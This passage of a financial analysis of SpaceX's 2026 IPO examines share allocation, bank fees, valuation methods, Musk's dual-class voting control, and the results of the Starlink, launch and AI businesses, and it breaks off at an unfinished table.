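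Individuals had ordered more than $100 billion of shares, according to CBS News' *SpaceX set to begin trading after raising $75 billion in record IPO*, which cites Bloomberg. If they received 20% of the full offering, they got at most 17 cents of shares for each dollar they ordered. Everyone else, mainly institutions, got between 28 and 46 cents, depending on which estimate of total demand is right. These figures are rough because they combine separate press reports, but individuals appear to have done well compared with other IPOs, while still getting a smaller part of what they ordered than the large funds did. Some individuals celebrated getting a single share, which had gained $26 by the end of the day.

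Americans could order shares through the banks or online brokers such as Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*TRADE. They paid the same price as institutional investors and bought at the same time.

The banks reserved up to 5% of the shares, about 28 million in the main offering, for employees and other people chosen by SpaceX's executives. The prospectus allows these to include business contacts and the executives' friends and family. They paid the same $135 as other buyers but were assured of better treatment than Robinhood customers. They could also sell immediately, because the lock-up on existing shareholders did not apply to these shares. If they bought the full 5% of the main offering, their combined gain at the first day's close was about $720 million.

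SpaceX offered individual investors in Germany, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden up to 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the main offering. The company could move any shares they did not take to buyers elsewhere, but it could not increase the European part, even if it enlarged the whole offering.

**Investors in China and Hong Kong.** According to press reports, the banks would not sell to investors in mainland China or Hong Kong. SpaceX made no public offering in either place, but the prospectus let the banks sell in other countries where local law allowed it. The lack of a public offering would therefore not have kept out Chinese institutions by itself, and excluding them would have been a deliberate choice.

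### What the banks earned

The 23 banks received $0.90 a share on the main offering, or $500 million, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026), a blog post that copies the figures from the cover of the final prospectus. That is 0.67% of the $75 billion main offering, or 0.58% of the total including the extra shares, on which the banks earned no fee.

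Banks commonly charge about 7% for a moderate-sized American IPO, a rate that would have cost SpaceX more than $5 billion. Very large offerings cost less in percentage terms because selling ten times as many shares doesn't take ten times the work. SpaceX's banks also took little risk. Underwriters commit to buying all the shares in the main offering if they buy any, so they lose money if investors back out. SpaceX's banks already had orders for about three or four times as many shares when they made that commitment.

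The banks also had other business with SpaceX. Affiliates of the five lead banks were lenders or administrators for a $20 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan used until the borrower finds permanent financing. Morgan Stanley had also advised SpaceX on buying xAI. A bank may accept a low fee on one deal to remain a candidate for the client's next one.

Press reports also said SpaceX demanded that the banks buy subscriptions to Grok, its AI model. If the banks agreed, they in effect returned part of their fee, and SpaceX's AI business gained customers who had a reason to subscribe other than the quality of the product. Unless the subscriptions were very large, they would matter little beside $500 million, but the demand would show how much bargaining power SpaceX had over its underwriters.

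### What the money is for

SpaceX says in its prospectus that it plans to use the net proceeds for AI computing, rockets and launch sites, larger satellite networks, and general corporate purposes. It gives no amounts and reserves "significant flexibility" for its managers. The company could therefore spend nearly all the money on AI without breaking a promise to buyers.

This part of the prospectus does not mention the Moon or Mars, although Johnsen's memo to shareholders in December 2025 included both among the purposes. Money for Starship would support both goals indirectly. CBS News nonetheless reported on the morning of the debut that the IPO would help finance a human colony on Mars.

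SpaceX's recent spending is a better guide to how it will use the IPO money than the list is. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $18.4 billion on capital expenditures, including $15.8 billion (86%) on the AI segment. Most of that quarter was over before the IPO money arrived. At the same rate, $85.7 billion would cover less than five quarters of capital spending, not counting cash from its businesses.

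On 23 June, SpaceX (2026) priced $25 billion of bonds, mainly to repay its largest short-term debt, a bridge loan, in full, so it did not need the IPO money for this. It also does not need IPO cash for its agreed purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, because the prospectus provides for paying the $60 billion price in new shares. At the end of June, SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell.

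## How $135 a share became $1.77 trillion

The $1.77 trillion valuation is the IPO price of $135 a share multiplied by the number of SpaceX shares, which can reasonably be counted in more than one way. Depending on which shares are included, the valuation at that price ranges from $1.59 trillion to $1.96 trillion.

The $1.77 trillion valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares outstanding just after the main offering. In its prospectus of 3 June, SpaceX listed 7,380,196,910 Class A shares and 5,695,668,265 Class B shares. At $135 each, they come to $1.765 trillion, which Weber (2026), in *SpaceX set for record IPO*, and much of the press rounded to $1.77 trillion.

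### Which shares to count

| Shares counted | Number (billions) | Value at $135 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that existed before the IPO | 12.52 | $1.690 trillion |
| All shares after the main offering (the headline figure) | 13.08 | $1.765 trillion |
| The headline count without Musk's unvested shares | 11.77 | $1.589 trillion |
| The headline count plus the over-allotment shares | 13.16 | $1.776 trillion |
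| The same, plus options and stock units | 13.80 | $1.864 trillion |
| The same, plus the shares promised to EchoStar | 14.07 | $1.899 trillion |
| The same, plus the shares for buying Cursor | 14.51 | $1.959 trillion |

The largest item in dispute is a block of 1,302,072,285 Class B shares that Musk holds but has not yet earned. They count as outstanding because SpaceX has issued them and Musk can vote them, but he can keep them permanently only if the company meets conditions that include establishing a city on Mars. Excluding them, on the view that this is unlikely, lowers the headline value by $176 billion.

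Stock options are not yet shares, but they will probably become shares. Each option gives its holder the right to buy a share from the company at a fixed price, called the exercise price. SpaceX had 492 million options outstanding, 350 million of which were Musk's. At $135 each, the underlying shares were worth $66.4 billion. Holders would have to pay the company about $6.6 billion for them, since the average exercise price was $27.65 for Class A and $8.22 for Class B, so the options were worth about $59.8 billion.

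Analysts usually make this correction by assuming that the company uses the exercise money to buy back its own shares. At $135 a share, $6.6 billion buys 49 million shares, so the 492 million options add only 443 million shares. The figure in the last row of the table then falls from $1.959 trillion to $1.952 trillion. The correction is small because SpaceX granted most of the options when its shares were cheap. If the average exercise price were $120, counting each option as a whole share would overstate the option's value ninefold.

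The company's restricted stock units, which are promises to give employees shares later, numbered about 153 million and count in full because they have no exercise price.

The last two rows involve purchases. SpaceX has agreed to buy radio spectrum from EchoStar, a satellite and telecommunications company, for cash and a fixed 261.8 million shares. Those shares would have been worth $11.1 billion at SpaceX's July 2025 share price and were worth $35.3 billion at the IPO price. The Cursor purchase is instead fixed at $60 billion of shares, so the number of new shares depends on the share price. It would be 444 million at $135 and 400 million at $150. SpaceX gets assets in return for its shares in both purchases, so the higher valuation is for a larger company.

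The headline share count is the right one for comparing SpaceX with other listed companies, whose market capitalisations normally also use shares outstanding. A better measure of what investors were paying for the business as it stood in June leaves out Musk's unvested shares and includes the stock units and the options, net of their exercise price. I calculate that valuation at about $1.68 trillion.

 

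The fullest share count gives IPO buyers the best estimate of what fraction of SpaceX their shares will represent in a few years. A holding that is 1% of the company by the headline count is about 0.9% by the fullest count.

The share count also keeps changing. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter lists 13.58 billion shares on 15 October, 3% more than after the IPO. At $135 a share, the company would be worth $1.83 trillion, so multiplying a recent share price by the June count understates its value.

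### Enterprise value

Enterprise value is market capitalisation plus debt minus cash, because someone who bought the whole company would take on its debts but also get its cash. With $29.1 billion of long-term debt and $90.3 billion of cash after the main offering, SpaceX had an enterprise value of about $1.70 trillion at the IPO price, based on the headline share count.

Selling new shares barely affects enterprise value. The over-allotment shares added $11.25 billion to both market capitalisation and cash, and the two increases cancel out. At the same price, the pre-IPO share count and $15.9 billion of cash give an enterprise value of $1.70 trillion. Enterprise value is therefore the better measure of what the market thinks the business itself is worth.

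The $1.77 trillion is SpaceX's market capitalization, not its enterprise value, which also accounts for debt and cash. The two are nearly the same for a company with little cash or debt, but for SpaceX they differed by $61 billion.

### About 95 times sales

SpaceX's price-to-sales ratio at the IPO was about 95. The headline valuation was 94.5 times its 2025 revenue of $18.674 billion, or 95.1 times with the over-allotment shares included.

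The $1.25 trillion valuation from the merger with xAI gives a ratio of valuation to revenue of 67, and the fullest share count gives 105. Changing the revenue figure has less effect. At the $1.77 trillion valuation, using revenue for the 12 months to March 2026, which was $19.3 billion, lowers the ratio to 91. When two published ratios for SpaceX differ widely, they most likely use different valuations.

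After the main offering, SpaceX's tangible assets minus its liabilities came to $7.85 a share, and $5.60 of that was money the new investors had just put in. They paid the other $127.15 of the $135 price for the prospect of future profits, about which outside analysts disagreed greatly.

### How Musk holds 82% of the votes

Class A and Class B shares have equal claims to dividends and to whatever remains if the company closes down. Nearly all of Musk's votes come from his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He owned most of that class after the main offering.

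| Musk's holding, without his options | With unvested shares | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shares | 6.07 billion | 4.77 billion |
| Part of the company | 46.4% | 40.5% |
| Value at $135 | $819 billion | $643 billion |
| Part of the votes | 82.4% | 78.0% |

Several other figures for his voting power circulate. investingLive gives 85.1%, which is his share before the IPO, including options he could exercise within 60 days. With those options, his share after the offering is 84.4%. The 88.4% sometimes cited is the voting power of all Class B shares combined, including those held by other people.

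Class B holders also have powers that don't depend on the overall vote. They elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. These rights don't expire. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, but not when it passes to family members or certain trusts, so Musk's heirs could inherit his control.

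Sales by other Class B holders therefore increase Musk's share of the votes. By 15 October, the number of Class B shares had fallen to 5.33 billion. If Musk's holding was unchanged, he had about 86% of the votes, more than at the IPO, even though the company had issued hundreds of millions of new shares.

### The shares that depend on Mars

SpaceX's board granted Musk one billion of the unvested shares in January 2026. They are split into 15 equal parts, each with a market capitalisation target, from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion in steps of $500 billion. The IPO price was high enough for the first three targets, but no part vests until SpaceX has also established a permanent colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants (Ervine, 2026, *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*).

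The other 302 million shares replaced an award from xAI. Under the old terms, Musk would have received ordinary Class A shares as the company's valuation rose, and he had already earned 25 million of them. In March 2026 SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including the shares he had earned, and gave him the same total number of Class B shares. To earn them, SpaceX must also complete data centres away from Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Its data centres drew about one gigawatt in March, a hundred-thousandth of that. In return for the harder condition, Musk got ten votes a share immediately.

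Both awards require Musk to still be working at SpaceX when the board certifies success, but neither has a deadline. He was 54 at the IPO. SpaceX describes the Mars award as an incentive to meet its long-term goals, and it may work as one, since Musk has talked about settling Mars for most of his career. So far its effect has been on voting, because the unvested shares carry a fifth of the company's votes.

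### What investors objected to

On 9 June, two days before the pricing, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large American pension funds, wrote to Musk and the board. Its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), asked for a single class of shares with one vote each. Failing that, the Council wanted the extra votes to expire within seven years unless each class of shareholders voted to keep them. It also asked for a mostly independent board, which Nasdaq doesn't require of a company that one person controls. The Council mistook the 88.4% for Musk's own voting power, but the error doesn't affect its argument.

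The council also objected to SpaceX's limits on lawsuits and shareholder proposals. To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must together own 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the IPO price. That figure counts Musk's unvested shares in the total, which raises the threshold by about $5 billion. Of the people in the prospectus's ownership table, only Musk and his fellow director Antonio Gracias, through his investment funds, own enough shares. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where the law has allowed such thresholds since 2025, according to The Texas Lawbook. A federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company.

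To submit a proposal, shareholders must hold 3% of the voting shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. All shareholders other than Musk together have less than 18% of the votes, so they cannot meet the second requirement without soliciting him.

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue that even if Musk is the best possible person to run the company, he may not share the gains fairly with investors. The charter lets him take business opportunities for his other companies, and he could arrange deals between them and SpaceX on terms that favour him. SpaceX bought about $131 million of Tesla Cybertrucks in 2025, according to National Law Review. In its third-quarter report, SpaceX also refers to the evaluation of a possible combination with Tesla, which would be a far larger conflict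 of interest.

Bebchuk and Kastiel also doubt that anyone can know whether Musk will still be the right leader at 74 or 84. In a later article, they cite Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, when he reportedly could not speak or write clearly. Nothing obliges Musk to give SpaceX his full attention, and he spent long periods away from Tesla while he was taking over Twitter and later working for the government. Bebchuk was an expert in a lawsuit over Musk's pay at Tesla, so he is not a neutral observer, but most of these points rest on terms that anyone can check in the prospectus.

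Their most serious objection is that Musk could sell most of his stock and remain in control. To elect most of the board, he needs more Class B shares than all other holders combined. The others held about 477 million after the offering, and his unvested shares alone come to 1.3 billion. Once his lock-up ends, he could therefore sell every share he has earned and still elect five of the eight directors and block his own removal.

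Musk would have less reason to avoid deals that hurt SpaceX if he owned less of it. Suppose a deal moves $10 billion of value from SpaceX to a company he owns outright. With 40% of SpaceX, he loses $4 billion as a shareholder, which is some deterrent, but with 10% he loses only $1 billion.

### The case for founder control

SpaceX mainly argues that it needs Musk. It calls his leadership, vision and expertise critical to its technology, and warns that losing him could disrupt its plans. It also argues that its takeover defences would force a bidder to negotiate with the board and perhaps offer better terms. Musk's 2013 email about impatient stock markets suggests a better argument, which is that a founder who cannot be outvoted can carry on through several bad quarters.

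Tian (2026) points out in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* that Warren Buffett and the founders of Alphabet used similar powers to make decade-long bets that succeeded, but that such powers also kept failing managers in place at many companies. The successes support giving a founder long-term control more strongly than they support letting him pass it on to his heirs, and the seven-year limit would have allowed shareholders to renew Musk's powers if things were going well.

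Others see the matter as one of free choice. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) treats the objections as serious but places them in a wider contest between states, in which companies choose a philosophy of governance along with a place to incorporate. Mark Uyeda, a member of the SEC, held that investors who dislike SpaceX's governance need not buy the shares, according to Epstein's *Public Company, Private Control*. That is a fair answer to people who pick their own stocks but a poor one for savers in index funds. Shareholder advocates told SpaceX in a letter, reported by Governance Intelligence, that these savers would end up with the stock whether or not they were comfortable with the risks.

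### Should weak voting rights lower the price?

A Class A vote decides nothing while Musk holds more than 80% of the votes, so losing it matters little in itself to a small investor. The share price should be lower because a controlling owner might take more than his share of the profits or stay too long. Investors have to weigh those risks against any extra profit they expect from letting Musk run the company without interference.

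The general evidence favours some discount. According to Morningstar, Caroline Escott of Railpen, a British pension investor, says companies with unequal voting rights and no time limit on them generally underperform. Bebchuk and Kastiel cite studies finding that the costs of such structures rise and the benefits fall the longer they last after an IPO. But an average across many companies is a rough guide to one as unusual as SpaceX, and neither professor estimates the size of the discount.

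Market prices do not show how much SpaceX's unequal voting rights affected its valuation. At some companies, both classes of shares trade, and the gap between their prices shows what investors will pay for votes. SpaceX's Class B shares lose their extra votes when sold, so they have no separate market price. The heavy demand at $135 shows that governance did not deter many buyers, but it does not show what they would have paid for the same company with equal votes.

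The risk seems modest while Musk has over $600 billion of vested stock at stake, but it would grow if he sold much of it. A pension fund that plans to hold the shares for 30 years has more reason to ask for a discount than someone who plans to sell within a year. Even so, a 5% discount would have been only $6.75 a share, less than half the $15 by which the opening trade exceeded the IPO price.

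## What Starlink and launch earned

Starlink, which has roughly 10 million subscribers, and the launch business brought in 83% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025. Starlink was the only segment with an operating profit, and the launch business lost money. The IPO valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, about 400 times Starlink's operating income. People often cite Starlink and launch to explain that valuation, but the two businesses' results fall far short of accounting for it.

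Operating income is revenue minus the costs of running a business, before interest and taxes. SpaceX's *2026 Information Leaflet* (2026), written for British investors, gives it for each segment over three years. The company's second-quarter results add figures for the first half of 2026.

| | Connectivity revenue | Connectivity operating income | Space revenue | Space operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
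| 2023 | $3.9 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.6 billion | about zero |
| 2024 | $7.6 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion | about zero |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.1 billion | –$0.7 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $7.5 billion | $2.8 billion | $1.6 billion | –$1.2 billion |

Starlink's revenue nearly tripled in two years and its operating income grew about ninefold, while revenue from rockets and spacecraft grew by 14%. By 2025 Connectivity supplied about 61% of the group's revenue, according to New Space Economy (2026), and Space supplied 22%.

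### Subscribers and what they pay

Starlink supplies a household with a dish and charges a monthly fee for internet access. It had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026, up from 5.0 million a year earlier, according to Kan (2026) in *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Starlink Has 10.3M Subscribers, $11.3B Revenue*. The count covers consumers and excludes airlines, shipping companies and armed forces, which Starlink also serves.

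In the first quarter of 2026, Starlink's average revenue per user (ARPU) was $66 a month. Multiplying that by the number of subscribers gives most of Starlink's consumer revenue. Starlink had 8.9 million subscribers at the end of 2025, according to The Information's *SpaceX's draft IPO filing* (2026), so the average over the quarter was about 9.6 million.

9.6 million × $66 × 3 months = $1.90 billion

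SpaceX reported consumer revenue of $2.15 billion for that quarter. The $250 million missing from the calculation is probably mostly sales of dishes and other one-off charges, which a monthly average would leave out. The same calculation for the second quarter gives $2.21 billion, which is $280 million less than the reported $2.49 billion, so the gap is fairly steady.

Businesses and governments paid the other $1.11 billion of the segment's first-quarter revenue. They include airlines that offer Starlink to passengers, ship operators that could not afford older satellite links, and customers of Starshield, a secure version of the network for governments.

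The segment also includes a service that connects ordinary mobile phones directly to satellites in places without masts. About 7.4 million devices used it each month across roughly 30 countries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Starlink Now Reaches More People Than Live in China and India Combined* (2026). SpaceX runs the service through local phone companies. The service is still small, using about 5 megahertz of radio spectrum, compared with the 65 megahertz that SpaceX is buying from EchoStar. The company plans to launch satellites for the new spectrum in 2027 and start the better service at the end of that year, so in June the phone service contributed more to investors' expectations than to SpaceX's financial results.

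### Why the average subscriber pays less

Starlink's monthly revenue per subscriber was $99 in 2023, $86 in early 2025 and $66 a year later. The Next Web's *Starlink is SpaceX’s cash machine, but the maths is getting harder* attributes the fall to expansion in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America, where Starlink charges much less than in America to match local incomes. Starlink's *Progress 2025* (2025) reports that the service launched in 35 new countries and territories that year. Kan also cites cheaper plans as a cause of the fall.

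The average can drop sharply without any existing customer paying less. If the 5.0 million subscribers of March 2025 had all stayed and kept paying $86, the 5.3 million newcomers would have paid about $47 each to bring the average across all 10.3 million to $66. The newcomers probably paid a little more than that, since some older customers will have switched to cheaper plans, but they clearly bring in much less than earlier customers.

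This makes subscriber growth a poor guide to revenue growth. Subscribers rose by 106% in the year to March 2026, but subscribers times monthly revenue per subscriber rose by only 58%, from $430 million a month to $680 million. An analyst who predicted the subscriber count exactly but assumed the price would stay at $86 would have overestimated that revenue by 30%. Forecasts to 2030 or 2040 have the same problem on a larger scale, because most of the people who still lack good internet access live in poorer countries.

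SpaceX has a good commercial reason to sell cheaply, though. Starlink's satellites circle the whole planet whether or not anyone below them subscribes, so a new customer in a thinly served country uses capacity that would otherwise go to waste. The main extra cost is the dish, and Kan reports that dishes and related equipment cost SpaceX 59% less than in 2022. This reasoning holds only until the satellites over a region are full, because SpaceX then has to launch more of them to serve customers who pay $47.

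So far the profits mostly support the strategy. From 2023 to 2025 revenue per subscriber fell by 18%, according to The Information, while the segment's operating margin (operating income as a percentage of revenue) rose from about 13% to 39%. In the first quarter of 2026, however, operating income was only 15% higher than a year earlier, at $1.19 billion, while revenue was 32% higher. Those were the latest results available to IPO buyers.

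Average monthly revenue per subscriber then held at $66 in the second quarter, although Starlink added a record 1.7 million subscribers. Bret Johnsen, the chief financial officer, warned on the August earnings call that expansion into new countries may push the average down again (SpaceX, 2026). With the 13.6 million subscribers Starlink had at the end of September, each $1 drop in the average would reduce annual revenue by $163 million.

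### Growth from businesses and governments

Connectivity revenue rose to $4.29 billion in the second quarter, and operating income rose to $1.66 billion, 79% more than a year earlier. Businesses and governments accounted for two thirds of the increase in revenue since the first quarter. Their payments rose 63% in those three months, to $1.81 billion.

The subscriber count is now a poor guide to Starlink's revenue. S&P Global (2026) found that Starlink added 4.2% fewer subscribers in the quarter than Wall Street analysts expected, but the segment's revenue was 9% above their forecasts.

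SpaceX combines business and government customers in one figure, so investors can't tell how much of the jump came from each. During the quarter it won Starshield contracts worth more than $6 billion over several years, mainly for two Space Force networks, one for communications and one for sensing. It also signed American Airlines and started service at four other airlines. The difference matters because monthly fees from airlines would be a steadier source of growth than a large payment at the start of a government contract.

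Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told analysts that the company had never lost a business customer. She expects businesses and governments to eventually bring in at least as much money as consumers do, and Musk expects substantially more. Musk admitted that this has taken a while because early Starlink service was patchy, and many companies that tried it then still think of it as a backup. SpaceX is hiring a sales force to change their minds.

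Connectivity revenue reached $5.25 billion in the third quarter, 69% more than a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*. Keith (2026), in *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%*, confirms that Starlink's 13.6 million subscribers are all consumers. If consumer revenue grew in step with the average number of subscribers, it was about $2.85 billion. Businesses and governments would then have supplied the other $2.4 billion, or 46% of the segment's revenue, up from 34% at the start of the year.

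| Connectivity in 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers at the end | 10.3 million | 12.0 million | 13.6 million |
| Revenue | $3.26 billion | $4.29 billion | $5.25 billion |
| Adjusted EBITDA | $2.09 billion | $2.60 billion | $3.50 billion |
| Operating income | $1.19 billion | $1.66 billion | about $2.5 billion (estimate) |

SpaceX's preferred measure of profit, adjusted EBITDA, leaves out interest, taxes, shares given to employees, and depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out. Depreciation is a real cost for Starlink because SpaceX has to replace each low-orbit satellite after about five years. Operating income includes that cost and is the better measure of what the network earns. The third-quarter estimate assumes that depreciation and employee shares cost slightly more than the $941 million of the previous quarter.

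### What a launch earns

The Space segment sells launches on Falcon rockets to satellite companies, NASA and the American military, and does development work under contract. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $648 million from 10 customer launches, an average of $65 million each, and another $314 million from development and related work.

These sales are quite profitable in themselves. Direct costs were 34% of revenue, and without research and development spending, the segment would have made $534 million in the quarter.

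The launch business is harder to grow. SpaceX made 78 launches in the first half of 2026, six fewer than a year earlier, although Shotwell said in August that Falcon was launching at its fastest pace ever. Second-quarter revenue rose 29% from the year before because customers bought larger and more expensive launches. Musk estimates that SpaceX carries 80% to 90% of everything that reaches orbit, so the company can't gain much by taking business from rivals. It still wins some when they are in trouble. In October 2026 the Space Force moved six launches to SpaceX while Vulcan, a competing rocket, was grounded, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Returns to Profitability With $4.4 Billion Third Quarter* (2026).

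### Launches of SpaceX's own satellites

Most Falcon launches carry SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so they bring in no launch revenue. In the second quarter, 28 of the company's 38 launches were internal, and they carried 82% of the total weight.

The revenue of SpaceX's three segments adds up exactly to the group total, with nothing subtracted for internal sales. Since a company can't record a sale to itself, Space evidently doesn't bill Connectivity at a market price for Starlink launches. American accounting rules treat the cost of getting equipment to where it will be used as part of the cost of that equipment. SpaceX would therefore add the cost of a Starlink launch to the cost of the satellites on board, and charge it against profits gradually over the satellites' working lives.

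The segment's costs are consistent with this treatment. Space's direct costs were $329 million in the second quarter. If they covered all 38 launches, each would have cost less than $9 million, which is implausibly cheap for a rocket that throws away its upper stage on every flight. The costs also rose from the first quarter to the second, as customer launches went up and internal ones went down.

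Connectivity's capital spending gives a rough upper limit for the cost of an internal launch. It was $1.37 billion in the quarter, or $49 million for each of the 28 launches. If that spending includes the launches, the $49 million also covers the satellites on board and a share of the ground stations. A competitor buying launches from SpaceX at the average customer price would pay $65 million per launch, excluding the satellites.

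If the two segments were separate companies, Space would have charged Connectivity for the 28 internal launches. At $65 million each, the average for customer launches, this would have added $1.8 billion to Space's revenue, nearly tripling it, and lowered Connectivity's profits for years afterwards. That price is probably too high for a routine Starlink flight, since the average includes demanding government missions, but a lower price would still raise Space's revenue and reduce Connectivity's profits. Space's reported revenue therefore leaves out its largest customer, and part of Starlink's profit comes from cheap rockets.

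### How Starship produces the loss

The Space segment broke even in 2024 and lost about $0.7 billion in 2025, mainly because of Starship. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $1.08 billion on research and development, more than its entire revenue of $962 million. That spending turned what would have been a $534 million profit into a $542 million loss. Research and development spending in the first half of the year was 65% higher than in the first half of 2025, and SpaceX attributes the rise to Starship. The segment also made $1.17 billion of capital investments in the second quarter, in items such as launch pads and factories, and most of that spending will reduce profits only in later years.

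According to Johnsen, Starship is meant to carry four times as much as a Falcon 9 and cut the cost of launching tenfold. The rocket's size accounts for the extra payload, but the lower cost depends on catching and reusing all of it. Falcon's upper stage burns up after each flight, while Starship's has a heat shield that should let it return. Starship is also part of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, where SpaceX is aiming for a landing in 2028.

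For the company's earnings, though, Starship's main job is to launch Starlink's next-generation V3 satellites, which SpaceX designed around the larger rocket. Each V3 satellite can send down a terabit of data per second, and a Starship can carry up to 60 of them, adding 20 times the capacity of a Falcon 9 launch, according to 24/7 Wall St. At the end of June, the network SpaceX had spent years building had 9,600 broadband satellites in orbit and could deliver about 800 terabits per second, which 14 full Starships could match.

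In August, Musk made the aggressive forecast that Starlink's revenue would grow tenfold even if the price per bit of data fell by 90%. Each V3 satellite has about 10 times the capacity of its predecessor, and he expects to launch about 10 times as many, which would increase capacity a hundredfold. He added that Starlink could carry most of the world's internet traffic in less than 10 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people will buy a hundred times as much satellite data. In cities, cable and fibre already offer fast connections, often at prices that Starlink would have to match. Musk expects robots and AI systems to create much of the new demand, but neither yet accounts for a significant share of Starlink's business. Extra capacity is worth most where existing satellites are full, because it should let SpaceX serve customers it now has to turn away or slow down.

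Starship was making progress by the autumn. In July, Flight 13 released 20 V3 satellites and brought the upper stage down gently in the ocean with its heat shield intact, and Musk declared the heat-shield problem solved. Flight 14 released more V3 satellites in September, as a photograph in *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) shows. Musk thinks customers will notice an improvement once about 1,000 of the new satellites are in orbit, which he expects around the second quarter of 2027. Launching that many would take at least 17 fully loaded flights. In August he also predicted that Starship would fly at least once a day within a year or so, far more often than any large rocket has flown.

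Starlink's surplus in the second quarter was almost enough to cover the Space segment's shortfall. Starlink's adjusted EBITDA exceeded its capital spending by $1.23 billion, while Space's fell short of its capital spending by $1.38 billion. Even if none of Starlink's surplus had gone to rockets, it would have covered only 8% of the quarter's $15.8 billion of capital spending on AI, far too little to support GeekWire's description of Starlink's satellites as paying for Musk's AI ambitions.

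### Starlink at 400 times its operating income

For Starlink alone to justify the $1.765 trillion valuation, it would have to be worth 399 times its 2025 operating income of $4.42 billion.

For comparison, large phone companies such as Verizon and AT&T have in recent years had market capitalisations of very roughly 6 to 15 times their operating income. Including their heavy debts would raise those multiples, but generally not above 20. The biggest technology companies, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, have mostly had market capitalisations of around 20 to 35 times their operating income.

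| Multiple of operating income | Value of Starlink on 2025 results | Part of the IPO valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (typical of a phone company) | $44 billion | 2.5% |
| 30 (typical of a technology giant) | $133 billion | 7.5% |
| 100 | $442 billion | 25% |
| 399 | $1.765 trillion | 100% |

Starlink deserves a higher multiple than any of these companies because it is growing much faster. A buyer in June was paying for operating income in 2030 and beyond, so using the 2025 figure without adjustment would have been a mistake. Results since then have already lowered the multiple. Estimated third-quarter operating income is about $10 billion annualized, and the IPO valuation is roughly 175 times that.

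At 30 times operating income, Starlink would have to earn $59 billion a year to justify the whole valuation, more than 13 times what it earned in 2025. Reaching that would take more than six years at 50% annual growth, and a buyer at the IPO price would only break even at that point. The tenfold increase in revenue that Musk forecasts would bring Starlink's operating income to $44 billion at the 2025 profit margin, and the IPO valuation would still be 40 times that.

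The launch business explains little of SpaceX's valuation. It has no profit, so it can't be valued at a multiple of profit. Even at 20 times revenue, a multiple investors usually reserve for very fast-growing software companies, it would be worth $82 billion, less than 5% of the total.

The best evidence for the common explanation is the February 2026 merger with xAI, which valued SpaceX without xAI at $1 trillion, four fifths of the combined company's value. But SpaceX was already planning data centres in orbit by then, so the $1 trillion wasn't for Starlink and launch alone. It was also about 270 times what those two businesses together earned in 2025.

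By June SpaceX was instead telling investors in its IPO documents that most of its future value lay in AI, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Boucher reports that the AI segment's revenue passed Starlink's in the third quarter, for the first time that year. Starlink gave IPO buyers a profitable, fast-growing business, which made the rest of the plan easier to believe, but at any multiple that investors normally pay, it accounted for less than half of the $135 price.

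## The AI business and the plan for data centres in orbit

AI was SpaceX's smallest segment in 2025. It took in $3.2 billion, or 17% of the group's revenue, and lost about $2 for every dollar it took in, according to a breakdown of the accounts by the venture investor Tunguz. Its AI revenue had barely grown since 2023, when it was about $2.9 billion. Even so, the segment received most of SpaceX's capital spending, and SpaceX told investors that AI had by far the largest market of its segments.

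In its prospectus, SpaceX argues that the economics of AI companies will depend on who has the cheapest computing. It measures this as cost per token, where a token is the fragment of text AI companies use as a billing unit. The cost depends on the AI model, the chips and the energy. SpaceX expects an advantage in chips and energy because it plans to design its own chips and use its own rockets to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is free. Cheaper tokens would then bring in more users and pay for better models.

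Under this argument, rockets and Starlink would be suppliers to a much larger AI business. Starlink and launch could not account for a $1.77 trillion valuation at any usual multiple, and several of SpaceX's other plans, such as asteroid mining, are for industries that do not exist. The case for growth therefore depended mostly on AI.

### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX estimates its total addressable market, meaning all the yearly spending it could compete for, at $28.5 trillion and calls it the largest in human history. The figure excludes China and Russia but is still nearly as large as the yearly output of the American economy.

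| Segment | TAM | SpaceX's revenue in 2025 | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | $0.37 trillion | $4.1 billion | 1.1% |
| Connectivity | $1.6 trillion | $11.4 billion | 0.7% |
| AI | $26.5 trillion | $3.2 billion | 0.01% |
| Total | $28.5 trillion | $18.7 billion | 0.07% |

The AI figure consists of $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications, $2.4 trillion for AI infrastructure, $760 billion for consumer subscriptions and $600 billion for digital advertising. Enterprise applications make up four fifths of the whole TAM. Businesses around the world spend more than $1 trillion a year on all software, so the $22.7 trillion presumably includes the pay of people whose work AI might do.

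SpaceX would need only a small percentage of this market to justify its valuation if it matured into a company worth 30 times its operating income, like a technology giant, and if operating income were 30% of its revenue.

| Aim | Value of the company | Operating income | Revenue | Share of the TAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
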